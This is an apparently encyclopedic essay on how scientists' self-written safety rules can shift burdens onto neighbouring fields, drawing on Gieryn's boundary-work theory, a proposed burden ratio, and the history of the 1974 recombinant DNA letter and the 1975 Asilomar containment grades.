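# Self-regulation in science and the burden on neighbouring fields: recombinant DNA, nuclear physics, gain-of-function research and frontier AI

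## Self-regulation in science and the idea of boundary-work

Self-regulation in science means that researchers write, and mostly enforce, the rules on their own research. These rules may forbid an experiment, require a safer laboratory for it, or recommend that an author withhold part of a paper. The best-known case is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on safety rules for the new technique of joining DNA from different organisms. Physicists and virologists have also written rules for themselves, and more recently so have the companies that build the most capable AI models.

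Every rule of this kind has a scope line, which defines which work the rule covers. Drawing the line takes technical knowledge, so the job usually goes to people who do the work and therefore have a stake in where the line falls. If they exempt their own experiments, they avoid delay and save money. If the public still wants something done about the hazard, the restrictions or the blame may then land on a neighbouring field, meaning a group that shares methods, materials or consequences with the rule-makers but had little say in the rule. Sociologists use the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists draw lines around their work to win authority or keep their freedom.

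### Why researchers regulate themselves, and how

The usual case for self-regulation starts from scientists' expertise. Laws about laboratory work can contain errors that a specialist would spot at once. In 2004 Mendocino County in California banned the growing of genetically modified organisms in an ordinance that wrongly defined DNA as a protein. After the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, legislators in five US states proposed bans on human cloning that covered identical twins but not the technique used to produce Dolly.

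Statutes are also slow to change. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Evidence soon suggested that at least half of all chemicals could do so at very high doses, but Congress did not update the law until 1996. A scientific society can amend its guidelines much faster. Its guidelines also still have some influence on researchers who move to a permissive country, beyond the reach of the statute, because they keep the same colleagues and reputation.

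Researchers also regulate themselves because they fear that a government will do it if they don't. By the late 1970s, leading scientists were saying openly that their freedom depended on responsible conduct. A rule that legislators recognise as weak will not stop them from legislating, so researchers who want to avoid legislation have some reason to be strict, at least where outsiders are looking.

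Critics reply that scientists who write their own rules are judging their own case. Researchers' own guidelines for work on embryonic stem cells have been fairly successful, but their efforts to police financial conflicts of interest, which affect their own income, have been much less successful.

Researchers have few formal powers over one another, and funding is the strongest means of enforcing their rules. An agency can make following a set of guidelines a condition of its grants and take the money back from anyone who ignores them. Committees at the researcher's own institution then do much of the checking. AIP's *The Week of August 24, 2026* (2026), a newsletter of the American Institute of Physics, reported that the US National Institutes of Health had released a draft policy that month that would strengthen the oversight of biohazard research by such committees. A privately funded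 laboratory can ignore grant conditions, however. People outside science can also use funding to enforce rules of their own. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) reported that the National Science Foundation planned to bar the use of its funds for research with entities that security officials at the Defense Department and other agencies had listed as security risks.

Journal editors can also refuse a paper, or ask the author to cut the details that would let a reader repeat a dangerous experiment, but by then someone has already done the experiment. Peer pressure works earlier and needs no funding. Scientists care a good deal about their standing with colleagues, and a researcher who expects to lose it may never begin the work. But peer pressure only works if colleagues agree on what counts as dangerous, so it depends on where the scope line is and who draws it.

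### Gieryn's theory

Thomas Gieryn's *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) begins with the old philosophical problem of what separates science from everything else. Karl Popper had proposed that a scientific theory must be refutable by evidence, and others had proposed different criteria. By the early 1980s a number of scholars had given up looking for a criterion, because each one proposed either applied to non-science too or failed to fit what scientists actually do.

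Gieryn observed that people routinely draw a line between science and non-science without waiting for philosophers to settle where it lies. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the National Science Foundation funds physicists but not psychics. Jobs, money and intellectual authority depend on these decisions, so demarcation is a practical problem for scientists. Gieryn therefore asked how scientists construct the boundary and what they gain from it, rather than where it really lies.

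Boundary-work is Gieryn's term for how scientists build a boundary between science and other activities. They pick out certain features of science, such as its methods, its values or the way it organises its work, and present them in public so that some other activity looks like non-science by contrast. Gieryn compared this to the use of a literary foil, as when Watson's presence helps readers know Sherlock Holmes better. A boundary object is a separate concept. It is an item, such as a map or a museum specimen, that several groups share and each use in their own way, which helps them cooperate across a boundary.

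Gieryn found that scientists do boundary-work for three purposes, and gave a case for each. The first is to expand their authority into areas where others hold it. John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, wanted public money and university places for science, but the churches and the engineers stood in his way. The churches had authority over education and the explanation of nature, while the engineers had built the railways and telegraphs, apparently without much help from scientists. Tyndall described science as practical and grounded in observed fact when he argued against the churches. When he argued against the engineers, he described it as a theoretical search for unseen causes, valuable as culture even if it made no money. The two descriptions were not entirely consistent, but each suited the rival he was arguing against.

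The second purpose is to keep authority and resources away from rivals who also claim to be scientists. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists said they could read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. The city's anatomists answered that phrenology was too vague to test and that its followers appealed to popular opinion instead of to experts. The anatomists won, and the leading phrenologist, George Combe, failed to get a university chair. The British Association for the Advancement of Science had no section for phrenology.

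The third purpose matters most for safety rules. Once scientists have money and authority, they need to keep others from controlling how they use them, and demands for control tend to come when research has produced something the public fears. Scientists defend themselves by separating the making of knowledge from its use. They argue that they produce the knowledge, and that the harm arises when engineers, companies and governments use it. In Gieryn's words, boundary-work here protects the members of a profession by "putting the blame on scapegoats from outside". In this account, blaming outsiders helps scientists keep their autonomy, because a worried government wants to control something and is easier to persuade to leave the laboratory alone if someone can point to another source of the trouble.

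### The 1982 report on science and national security

Gieryn's example of the third purpose came from a dispute still under way when he wrote. Officials in the Reagan administration believed that the Soviet Union was using American technology to build up its military strength, and that it got some of this technology through open science. One of them, Lawrence Brady of the Commerce Department, compared Soviet intelligence to a gigantic vacuum cleaner and listed academics' wish to remain free of government regulation among the country's weak points. In August 1982, Defense Department officials warned speakers at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego, some only days before their talks, that their unclassified papers might break export rules or the terms of their contracts. Speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers.

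By then a panel at the National Academy of Sciences had finished deliberating on the question. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), is dated that September. Gieryn found four steps in the report's argument.

First, the panel marked off a core of science, based mainly in universities, that seeks knowledge for its own sake. Its members share theories and facts about nature rather than the "know-how" or "recipes" that a factory could use to make hardware.

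Second, the panel found that very little of the leakage came from this core. It blamed the serious losses on legal purchases of equipment, spying, illegal conduct by some individuals and corporations in international trade, and resale through third countries.

The third step was to argue that controls would do harm. Good scientists would avoid militarily sensitive subjects, which would weaken American weapons research. If exchanges with the Soviet Union were limited, Americans would lose access to fields in which Soviet scientists were strong, such as plasma physics. Errors would go uncorrected for longer if fewer people could check results, and military and civilian innovation would slow.

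Fourth, the panel recommended replacing security through secrecy with "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead by doing better research. That takes money, and the panel pointed out that federal funding of university research had levelled off some fifteen years before.

In the first step, which concerns control, university science is presented as so separate from technology that it has little to offer a Soviet weapons designer, but in the last, which concerns support, it is presented as the foundation of American technology, including military technology. Gieryn acknowledged that the two claims do not strictly contradict each other, since basic knowledge can eventually lead to products. He was interested in how the boundary is sharp where it keeps regulators out, but blurred where a sharp one might discourage funding.

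Gieryn's reading is persuasive, but it makes the National Academies panel's line look simpler than it was. He quoted the main recommendation as an unqualified statement that the government should place no restrictions on any area of university research. The full sentence covers research "be it basic or applied", but makes an exception for work involving a technology that meets four criteria. The technology must be developing fast, with a short path from basic science to application. It must have direct military uses, or have both civilian and military uses and involve production techniques. Its transfer must be likely to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term advantage. Finally, the United States must be the only source, or share the field only with friendly countries whose controls are as secure as its own.

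The formal scope was set by hazard rather than by whether the science was pure or applied, and it could in principle include a university laboratory. The National Academies panel admitted that know-how was becoming more common on campuses, and it named part of microelectronics as a grey area. For such areas, it accepted real burdens on universities. Government contracts could bar nationals of designated countries from a project, and a funding agency could have 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, but no power to order them. The panel also wanted export rules, where these were workable, to apply evenly to universities and industry.

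The panel's 19 members included not only professors, who might be expected to defend their own, but also a former director of the National Security Agency, a former under secretary of defense and several industrial executives. The Defense Department was among the sponsors. Intelligence officials gave the panel classified briefings but showed it no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a significant loss. The panel noted that this did not prove that the Soviets had no interest in American campuses. Still, if the leaks did come mostly from equipment sales and spies, the panel was right to say so, even though that conclusion was convenient for universities.

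One feature of the criteria does favour the panel that wrote them. The panel counted the benefits of openness over the long term, because American strength ultimately depended on free research, but counted the dangers only over the near term. University science takes the longest to show military value, and the panel itself spoke of applications perhaps 10 to 20 years away, so nearly all of it passes a near-term test. The panel reasoned that American industry could turn new findings into products faster than its rivals and so would stay ahead even if everybody read the same journals. Whether that reason was good enough depends on facts about industry and the Soviet Union, which an analysis of rhetoric cannot establish. Gieryn left the merits of the recommendations for national security to the public and its legislators.

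The distinction between fundamental and restricted research partly survived in the years that followed. In 1985 President Reagan directed that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted to the maximum extent possible. More recently, Congress has restricted funding. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, the Defense Department may not fund universities that conduct fundamental research in collaboration with entities on a government list, according to a summary by the Association of American Universities (AAU). The act for fiscal 2026 extended the funding limits. These limits apply even when the research is called fundamental.

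### Strains, interests and good faith

Gieryn denied that Tyndall and the panel simply said whatever benefited them, and his reasons draw on two older theories of ideology. In strain theories, which sociologists associate with Talcott Parsons, people produce ideologies to cope with conflicting demands in their social roles. In interest theories, which go back to Marx, people use ideologies in a struggle for advantage. Sociologists often treated the two as rivals, but Gieryn used each to explain something different.

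Science is both theoretical and empirical, and both pure and applied. Anyone may check its claims, though in practice only experts can. A scientist who describes either side of one of these strains is telling the truth, and interests guide which side the scientist describes on a given occasion. Gieryn therefore held that nobody could accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the panel of "bad faith". Self-interest alone would be an adequate explanation only if the public were very gullible and scientists thoroughly cynical, while an explanation based only on strain would leave out the fact that scientists, like everyone else, compete for money and power.

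This makes safety rules hard to assess. Boundary-work consists in selecting among true statements, so checking a rule sentence by sentence will often turn up no falsehoods. Asking whether its authors are sincere does not help much either, since they may well be.

The theory is hard to test, because if science has both of two opposite features, an analyst can nearly always find some interest served by the one chosen. Gieryn's best evidence is that Tyndall changed his description of science when he changed opponents, and that the panel changed its description between one part of its argument and another. A group that kept to a single account of its work even when that account harmed its interests would be a counterexample.

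Gieryn's three main cases each set science against something that ended up outside it: religion and engineering in the first, phrenology in the second, and corporations and spies in the third, which dates from 1982. Near the end of the article, he added that the same style was "no doubt useful" for marking off disciplines, specialties and theoretical orientations within science. His one citation for this suggestion was to Robert Kohler, a historian of biochemistry who had described disciplines as political institutions that divide up academic territory and hand out privileges and responsibilities. Gieryn did not work out a case of this kind.

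Safety rules need this extension because the people on the other side of a rule's scope line are often scientists too. They may use the same equipment and publish in the same journals, so a claim that they are not doing science would not be credible. Whoever writes the rule has to make a narrower claim, for instance that the neighbours' organisms are more dangerous or their laboratories less careful. Unlike Tyndall's claims, these are about hazards, and evidence can show them to be right or wrong.

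## When a safety rule shifts the burden to another field

Safety rules take money and time to follow, and a claim that a neighbouring field's work is more dangerous helps determine who bears that burden. A burden-shifting line is a scope line that gives the rule's writers less of the burden than their share of the hazard justifies, and gives another group more than its share justifies. If a rule is too lenient on its writers but doesn't overburden another group, it is weak but not burden-shifting, and the public bears the remaining risk.

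A safety rule can shift several kinds of burden to another field. The most visible is restriction, such as a ban, a delay or a limit on the size of an experiment. Another is safety work, such as building detectors or developing vaccines, which requires staff and funding. A third is blame, which can do damage even before an accident because a field with a reputation for danger will find it harder to raise money and resist new rules. The last is the burden of proof. Suppose a rule lets one group's experiments continue until somebody shows that they are dangerous, but stops another group's until that group shows that they are safe. If nobody has good evidence either way, only the first group can continue its experiments.

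Exempting an experiment from a safety rule is a decision, even though it can look as if nobody has made one. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) made a similar argument about law in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. When the victim of a car accident has to bear the loss, they pointed out, the state has granted the driver an entitlement to be free of liability and will enforce it. In the same way, an exemption entitles researchers to do the experiment, and anyone who objects has to live with the risk or argue for a change.

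### Measuring the shift

A simple measure of the shift is the burden ratio, which is a group's share of the burden divided by its share of the expected harm. Expected harm is the probability of each accident multiplied by the damage it would do, summed over all accidents. A ratio of 1 means that a group bears a burden in proportion to the danger it creates.

In an invented example, two groups of chemists work with the same toxin, and the first group writes the safety rule for both. The rule costs $10 million a year, of which the first group pays $2 million and the second pays $8 million.

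| Group | Share of expected harm | Share of burden | Burden ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 60% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Neighbours | 40% | 80% | 2.0 |

If the cost were split in proportion to the harm, the authors would pay $6 million, so the line saves them $4 million a year, which the neighbours pay instead. When these two groups account for all the harm and all the cost, one ratio can be below 1 only if the other is above 1. If a government paid half the cost, both could be below 1.

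Environmental researchers already use a measure of this form. Tessum, Apte and colleagues (2019), in *Inequity in consumption of goods and services adds to racial–ethnic disparities*, compared the fine-particle pollution that groups of Americans breathe with the pollution that their consumption causes. Black Americans breathed 56% more than they caused (a ratio of 1.56) and Hispanic Americans 63% more (1.63), while the rest of the population, most of it white, breathed 17% less (0.83). The comparison with the burden ratio is inexact because Tessum and colleagues counted harm that people suffer, whereas the burden ratio counts what people give up to prevent harm.

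They could also draw on data for more than 5,000 types of pollution source. Researchers in a new field have nothing comparable. Often the accident they fear has never happened, so nobody can estimate how frequent it would be. If it still hasn't happened ten years after the rule, that may be because the rule worked or because the hazard was never real. The people best able to judge the danger are usually those whose work is in question.

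Even good data would not settle whom to hold responsible. Tessum and colleagues noted that one can assign the same pollution to the factory that emits it, to the product or to the person who buys the product. One could likewise assign the harm from a published experiment to the laboratory, to its funder or to the criminal who copies it. Scientists who separate the making of knowledge from its use, as Gieryn described, assign it to the criminal. *Methodological Design Choices Can Affect Air Pollution Exposure Disparity Estimates*, a case study of pollution from Californian farming, found that smaller choices, such as the study area and comparison population, could also change the size and order of the disparities between groups.

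The ratio is therefore more useful for working out what share of the expected harm would make a line proportionate. The authors in the invented example bear 20% of the burden, so their line is proportionate only if they cause 20% of the expected harm, and a critic can ask whether that is believable without knowing the true figure. If serious estimates of the authors' share of the harm run from 40% to 70%, their burden ratio lies between 0.5 and 0.29, and the line favours them on every estimate. If the estimates run from 10% to 70%, the ratio can't show whether the line favours them. The ratio also works better for one kind of burden at a time, because a year's delay and a damaged reputation have no common unit.

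### Why authors might favour themselves

The argument that self-regulation tends to shift the burden to other fields has three premises: the scientists who write a rule decide what it covers, they know their own work best and value it most, and people in the other fields are absent when the rule is written. If these premises hold, the rule will tend to favour the scientists who wrote it.

The first premise is close to a definition of self-regulation, although funders and legislators limit the choice. Some survey evidence supports the second. In *Bounded research ethicality*, Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) asked researchers in Sweden how well people in their own field followed good research practice, compared with people in other fields. Of nearly 11,000 who answered, 29% rated their own field higher and 8% rated it lower. When they compared themselves with their peers, 44% thought they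 did better and fewer than 1% thought they did worse.

That bias is real but modest, since 63% rated their own field as equal to others. The survey also had little to do with safety, because only one of the eight rules of good practice that Lindkvist and colleagues showed respondents concerned harm to people, animals or the environment. Most of the other rules were about honesty and openness, and none of the respondents was drafting a rule that would bind another field.

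The case for the third premise comes from the study of regulation. In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty reviews John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's book *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) and summarises their account of why regulators overlook some of the harm they cause. People harmed outside a regulator's jurisdiction have an "omitted voice", so the regulator can easily leave them out when weighing a rule's effects. A committee of researchers is in much the same position, because it answers to its own colleagues and none of its members is responsible for assessing the burden on laboratories in neighbouring fields. The premise does not hold in every case, but a list of who attended will often show whether it does.

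The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. People who know their own work best also know its dangers best, and that knowledge could make them stricter with themselves. So could the fear that a legislature will step in. The argument works only where their attachment to their work outweighs both. Anyone making the argument has to show this for each rule and consider other explanations for where the rule sets its limit.

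### Four explanations of the same line

The first explanation is self-interest, which need not be deliberate. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), business students played the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence, guessed what a judge had awarded, and were rewarded for accuracy. The plaintiffs' guesses still averaged about $21,800 higher than the defendants'. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes this kind of bias to selective evaluation of information. Researchers who sincerely weigh the hazards of their own field may evaluate the evidence just as selectively.

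People's standards of fairness also depend on their position. In an older experiment that Babcock and colleagues describe, one person had worked seven hours for $25, and subjects were asked what would be fair pay for someone who had worked ten. Subjects who had worked the ten hours said $35.24 on average, almost exactly the proportionate amount, while those who had worked seven said $30.29. A field that causes most of a hazard may likewise think it fairer to divide the burden equally than in proportion to each field's share of the hazard.

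If self-interest explains where authors draw a line, the line should match their interests and move when those interests change. Sincere bias is harder to tell from deliberate advantage-seeking, but the lawsuit experiment offers one way. Some pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The gap between their guesses shrank to about $4,700, and only 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the other pairs. In earlier research by the same group, warning people about the bias had no effect, because they expected their opponents to be biased but thought themselves immune. By analogy, listing the hazards of the work they exempted should lead sincerely biased authors to move their line, but not authors who are deliberately protecting themselves. The analogy is loose because the participants were students in a single half-hour dispute.

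The second explanation is that the authors know more about their own work. They can write detailed rules for experiments they do every week, but only crude ones for a neighbouring field. If this is right, a blanket ban will cover some harmless work in that field, and some dangerous work will escape the rules because the authors have never heard of it. The authors should also welcome corrections from the neighbours, whereas self-interested authors would resist any that left them worse off.

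The third explanation is that the authors have given the task to whoever can do it most cheaply. The idea comes from accident law. Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* credits Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* with supplying terms still used in the field's debates, including "cheapest cost avoider". Calabresi and Melamed argued that, for efficiency, the costs of accidents or pollution should fall on the party that can avoid them most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. Suppose $1 million of monitoring in the neighbours' laboratories would prevent as many accidents as $5 million of changes in the authors' own. On this reasoning, the neighbours should do the monitoring, even if the authors cause 60% of the harm.

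This is the best defence of a line with a lopsided burden ratio, but it doesn't settle who should pay. Calabresi and Melamed treated the distribution of wealth as a separate question from efficiency. A safety rule can require the neighbouring fields to do the monitoring and the rule's authors to pay $600,000 towards it. The precaution still costs only $1 million, and each group pays in proportion to the harm it causes. An offer to pay is therefore good evidence that the authors were thinking about efficiency, since self-interest alone gives them little reason to make one.

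The least-cost argument also depends on facts that the people writing the rule may not have. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) studies accidents that either of two parties could prevent, such as a collision between two barges. If neither knows what prevention would cost the other, neither can tell which of them a court will hold responsible. Care by either one also lowers the risk of liability for both, so each relies partly on the other and both take too little care. Fines for breaking a stated duty avoid this problem because they apply whether or not an accident follows. This is a reason to have a rule that assigns the duty to somebody, even if it assigns it to the neighbours. But the paper describes an ideal public regulator, whereas a field that writes rules for itself and its neighbours is one of the parties that could prevent the accident. The analysis also covers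 only accidents where one party's care makes the other's unnecessary. If a hazard needs precautions on both sides, one side's lower costs are no reason for it to do everything.

Calabresi and Melamed argued that when nobody knows who can avoid a harm most cheaply, the costs should go to the party that can most easily correct a mistake by inducing the cheaper avoider to act. A small, organised group of authors can usually approach scattered researchers in neighbouring fields more easily than those researchers can approach the group. If so, uncertainty about costs is a reason to leave more of the burden with the authors.

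The fourth explanation is that the authors chose a line their colleagues would accept. A modest rule that people follow may prevent more harm than a strict one they ignore. If this explanation is right, the line should spare work that is common or prestigious in the field, even if the authors do none of it themselves, and early drafts should be stricter than the final version. The need for colleagues' acceptance may justify leniency towards them, but not extra severity towards outsiders whose agreement nobody sought.

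All four can produce the same line, and several may contribute to one rule. They are easier to tell apart when circumstances change.

| Explanation | If the authors take up the neighbours' method | If a funder offers to pay for the authors' precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Limits on the method loosen | The authors accept more limits on their own work |
| Better knowledge | Rules for the method become more detailed, and perhaps stricter | No change |
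| Least-cost avoider | No change, unless prevention becomes cheaper or dearer | No change, since the total cost is the same |
| Acceptance by colleagues | Little change until many colleagues take it up too | Colleagues tolerate a stricter rule |

### Capture, ethics-washing and side effects

A safety rule that shifts the burden to another field is easy to confuse with regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the public body that is supposed to regulate it. Self-regulation has no separate body to capture, so making the regulator more independent is not possible unless somebody else takes over the rule.

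The debate about capture bears on how authors should write a scope line. The legal scholar Donald Hornstein argued that technical procedures for comparing risks favour interests that can afford scientists and lawyers. Esty replied that open analysis with clear decision rules is harder to distort than policy made without it. A technical definition of "dangerous" in a scope line can hide the fact that it favours its authors, but if they publish their criteria and reasons, researchers in neighbouring fields can at least check them.

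Critics use the term "ethics-washing" for adopting ethical commitments that improve an organisation's reputation and change little else. Such commitments barely restrict anyone, so there is little burden to shift. A rule that shifts its burden to another field may be strictly enforced and may prevent a good deal of harm, but the wrong people bear much of that burden.

Ordinary side effects come from how people respond to a rule. As Esty recounts, Graham found that American fuel-economy standards led to smaller cars, which put people at higher risk of injury and death in crashes. No one had drawn a line assigning this risk to drivers. Graham and Wiener's "risk transfer", in which the same type of risk falls on a different population, is closer to burden-shifting. For example, a well-organised town may keep out an incinerator, which then goes to a town with less influence. A risk transfer moves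 the harm itself, whereas a burden-shifting line moves the burden of preventing it, though one rule could do both.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a safety rule restricts its authors most. They cause 60% of the expected harm and bear 80% of the burden, so their ratio of burden to harm is 1.33, while their neighbours' is 0.5. By the definition, this rule does not shift the burden, and it counts against the argument that authors favour themselves. A critic could say, perhaps correctly, that the authors were trying to win public trust or keep the right to write the next rule. But if lenient and strict rules are both taken as proof of self-interest, no rule could count as evidence against it.

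The critic has a better objection, which is that the burden ratio ignores the size of each group's budget. If the group that wrote the rule pays $8 million out of a budget of $400 million, it will hardly notice, while a cost of $2 million could close a neighbouring laboratory that lives on $5 million. A wealthy group can pay the most under its own rule and still come out ahead, because the rule removes its competitors. Anyone assessing a costly rule therefore also has to consider what each group can afford.

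The other hard case is when the neighbouring field really is more dangerous. If the neighbours cause 80% of the expected harm and bear 80% of the burden, both ratios are 1 and the line is proportionate, even if the field that drew it had selfish reasons. The neighbours may well protest, and their protest deserves as much suspicion as the rule. In the Swedish survey, researchers in every broad area tended to rate their own field above others, so each side is likely to think the other is the problem.

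However, a safety rule can be disproportionate even when the scientists who wrote it are right that neighbouring fields are more dangerous. If the neighbours cause 70% of the harm and bear 95% of the burden, their ratio of burden to harm is 1.36. The ratio for the scientists who wrote the rule is 0.17, which means they bear only about a sixth of the burden that their share of the harm would justify.

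## Grading one's own experiments as safe: the Asilomar conference of 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from two different organisms and join the pieces into one molecule, which they called recombinant DNA. They used the enzyme EcoRI, which cuts DNA at a particular short sequence and leaves ends that stick to any other DNA it has cut. Another enzyme, ligase, seals the join. Researchers usually copied the new molecule in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Many bacteria carry plasmids, which are small rings of DNA separate from the chromosome. A researcher can splice foreign DNA into a plasmid and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which passes copies on when it divides. A phage, a virus that infects bacteria, can also carry foreign DNA into a bacterium, where it is copied.

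Some of the experiments that this made possible looked dangerous. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so a strain that picked up a harmful gene in a laboratory might spread from one careless researcher to other people. In February 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on rules that sorted the experiments into grades of risk. Most of those who did the sorting worked in the fields they were grading, so the conference is a good test of whether scientists are lenient when they judge their own work.

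### A telephone call in 1971

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He later said he aimed to use the virus to carry new genes into mammalian cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*. That June she described the plan to a summer class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. The instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could give people cancer.

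Pollack telephoned Berg on 28 June to object, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. (Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, from 1975 to 1981, and so had a stake in how this history came out.) Berg argued back and was "quite annoyed", by his own account in an interview that Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, quotes. But he asked other scientists for their opinions, and that autumn he postponed the experiment. Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, also drafted a letter of warning to *Science* and *Nature*. They never sent it, as Pollack recalls in an article with a co-author, Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*

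Berg's delay of his own work allowed neighbouring researchers to overtake his laboratory. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how the pause on tumour viruses created an opportunity for Stanley Cohen, who studied plasmids at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory in San Francisco supplied EcoRI. By March 1973 they had joined plasmids carrying genes for antibiotic resistance and grown the hybrid in *E. coli*. Later that year John Morrow, another of Berg's students, helped them put frog DNA into bacteria. Berg learned of the experiment only afterwards and was upset that others had done it first.

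### The letter of 1974

Boyer described the plasmid experiment at a meeting in June 1973, and the scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the hazards. Berg chaired it. Seven scientists, none of them a plasmid specialist, met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. Cohen had asked to join, but Berg reportedly told him that the committee would consist of cancer researchers. Cohen worried that the committee would harm research in his area and threatened to publish his own letter. Berg then asked him to sign the committee's letter. Fredrickson takes this episode from a book by the journalist John Lear.

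The letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Its eleven signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until the hazards were better understood or could be contained. Type I experiments built new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. Type II experiments joined DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA. For a third type, which joined ordinary animal DNA to plasmids or phages, the signatories asked only that scientists weigh the experiment carefully first.

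The committee's mild treatment of the third type is odd, because it had much the same worry about that type as about tumour viruses. It noted in the letter that the DNA of many animal cells contains sequences in common with such viruses. David Baltimore, a virologist at MIT who was at the April meeting, later described the decision as strategic. In an interview that Grace quotes, he said the recommendations on the first two types "were obvious enough that people would accept them". The case against the third type was vaguer and more convoluted, and the committee thought that a strong line on it would make people less likely to accept the whole letter.

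This is direct evidence for one of the rival explanations of a scope line, that scientists draw it where their colleagues will accept it, but it does not rule out self-interest. The letter mentioned the frog experiment and unpublished work in which Boyer and two other signatories, David Hogness and Ronald Davis, had put fruit-fly DNA into plasmids and phages. These were experiments of the third type, so a stricter letter would have stopped work its signatories were doing. However, Hogness, Davis, Boyer and Cohen all joined after the April meeting, and it is unclear how much they influenced the wording.

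Richard Roblin, who drafted the letter, recalled a different argument for the distinction, that concern "should reflect our current knowledge and not our ignorance". Scientists had some idea of how a tumour virus's genes might behave in a bacterium, but they could say little about an unknown stretch of animal DNA. On this reasoning, researchers are freer to do an experiment the less anyone knows about it, and critics have to supply the evidence of danger.

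The two types of experiment that the letter did stop included work by its own signatories. Berg's SV40 experiment was of the second type, and Cohen's research on resistance plasmids came close to the first. Berg does not seem to have wanted to hold back rivals, because he left alone the obvious target, the third type, in which Morrow, Cohen and Boyer had beaten his laboratory. Still, the pause slowed his rivals and required little more of him, since he had already given up his experiment. Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

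### Three panels grade their own fields

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg took suggestions for the guest list and made the final choice himself. Three panels were to recommend rules for plasmids and phages, for animal viruses, and for DNA from eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and yeasts). Most members of each panel did the work in question themselves.

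Only the animal-virus panel recommended mild rules, though all three panels should have done so if researchers go easy on their own experiments. In a two-page report, it said that most of the experiments could go ahead under existing National Cancer Institute guidelines for moderate-risk tumour viruses. Sambrook, who had helped Pollack draft the warning of 1971, signed the report. The only member who refused was Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who wanted such experiments to wait until safer carriers for the DNA were available. A day later the panel moved closer to his view and asked for biological as well as physical barriers.

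The plasmid panel, whose members included Cohen and the microbiologist Stanley Falkow, wrote what Fredrickson calls a most conservative report, with extensive rules for many classes of experiment. One member, Roy Curtiss, had already stopped his own Type I experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. The eukaryote panel was also strict, putting every "shotgun" experiment, in which a researcher inserts random pieces of an organism's whole genome, in its highest hazard class. Two of its members, Hogness and Davis, had been cloning fruit-fly DNA.

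The plasmid panel's strictness annoyed many attendees. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal disease, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that could cause an epidemic. They admitted sheepishly that they had probably all had too little. James Watson, who had co-discovered the structure of DNA and signed the 1974 letter, called for ending the moratorium without adopting the panel's categories of restriction.

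### The grades

On the last night the organising committee turned the three reports into a single statement. The committee's five members were Berg, Baltimore, Roblin, Maxine Singer of the National Cancer Institute and Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist at Cambridge in England. They published the final version in June as *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975).

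The conference's summary statement defined four grades of containment. Minimal-risk experiments required the usual precautions of a clinical laboratory, such as wearing a lab coat and not eating at the bench. Low-risk experiments also required a ban on drawing liquids into a pipette by mouth, and safety cabinets for procedures that release droplets into the air. Moderate-risk experiments required gloves, a laboratory under negative pressure so that air leaks in rather than out, and in most cases bacteria and plasmids too weak to thrive outside the laboratory. High-risk experiments required airlocks, showers at the exit, and treatment of waste and outgoing air.

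| Experiment | Grade |
|---|---|
| Joining DNA from bacteria, plasmids or phages that exchange genes in nature | Minimal |
| Joining DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily exchange genes | Low or above |
| Bacterial experiments with pathogens, or with genes that could make the recipient more harmful | Moderate or high |
| Making a human pathogen resistant to further useful antibiotics | Moderate or high |
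| Putting animal-virus DNA into bacteria | Moderate, with weakened bacteria; some purified pieces could use existing strains, and drop to low once safer ones existed |
| Putting random DNA from warm-blooded vertebrates into bacteria | Moderate, with weakened bacteria |
| Putting random DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates or lower eukaryotes into bacteria | Low, with the safest bacteria available |
| Putting purified, non-toxic DNA of known function into bacteria | Low |
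| Cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, or growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make harmful products | Deferred |

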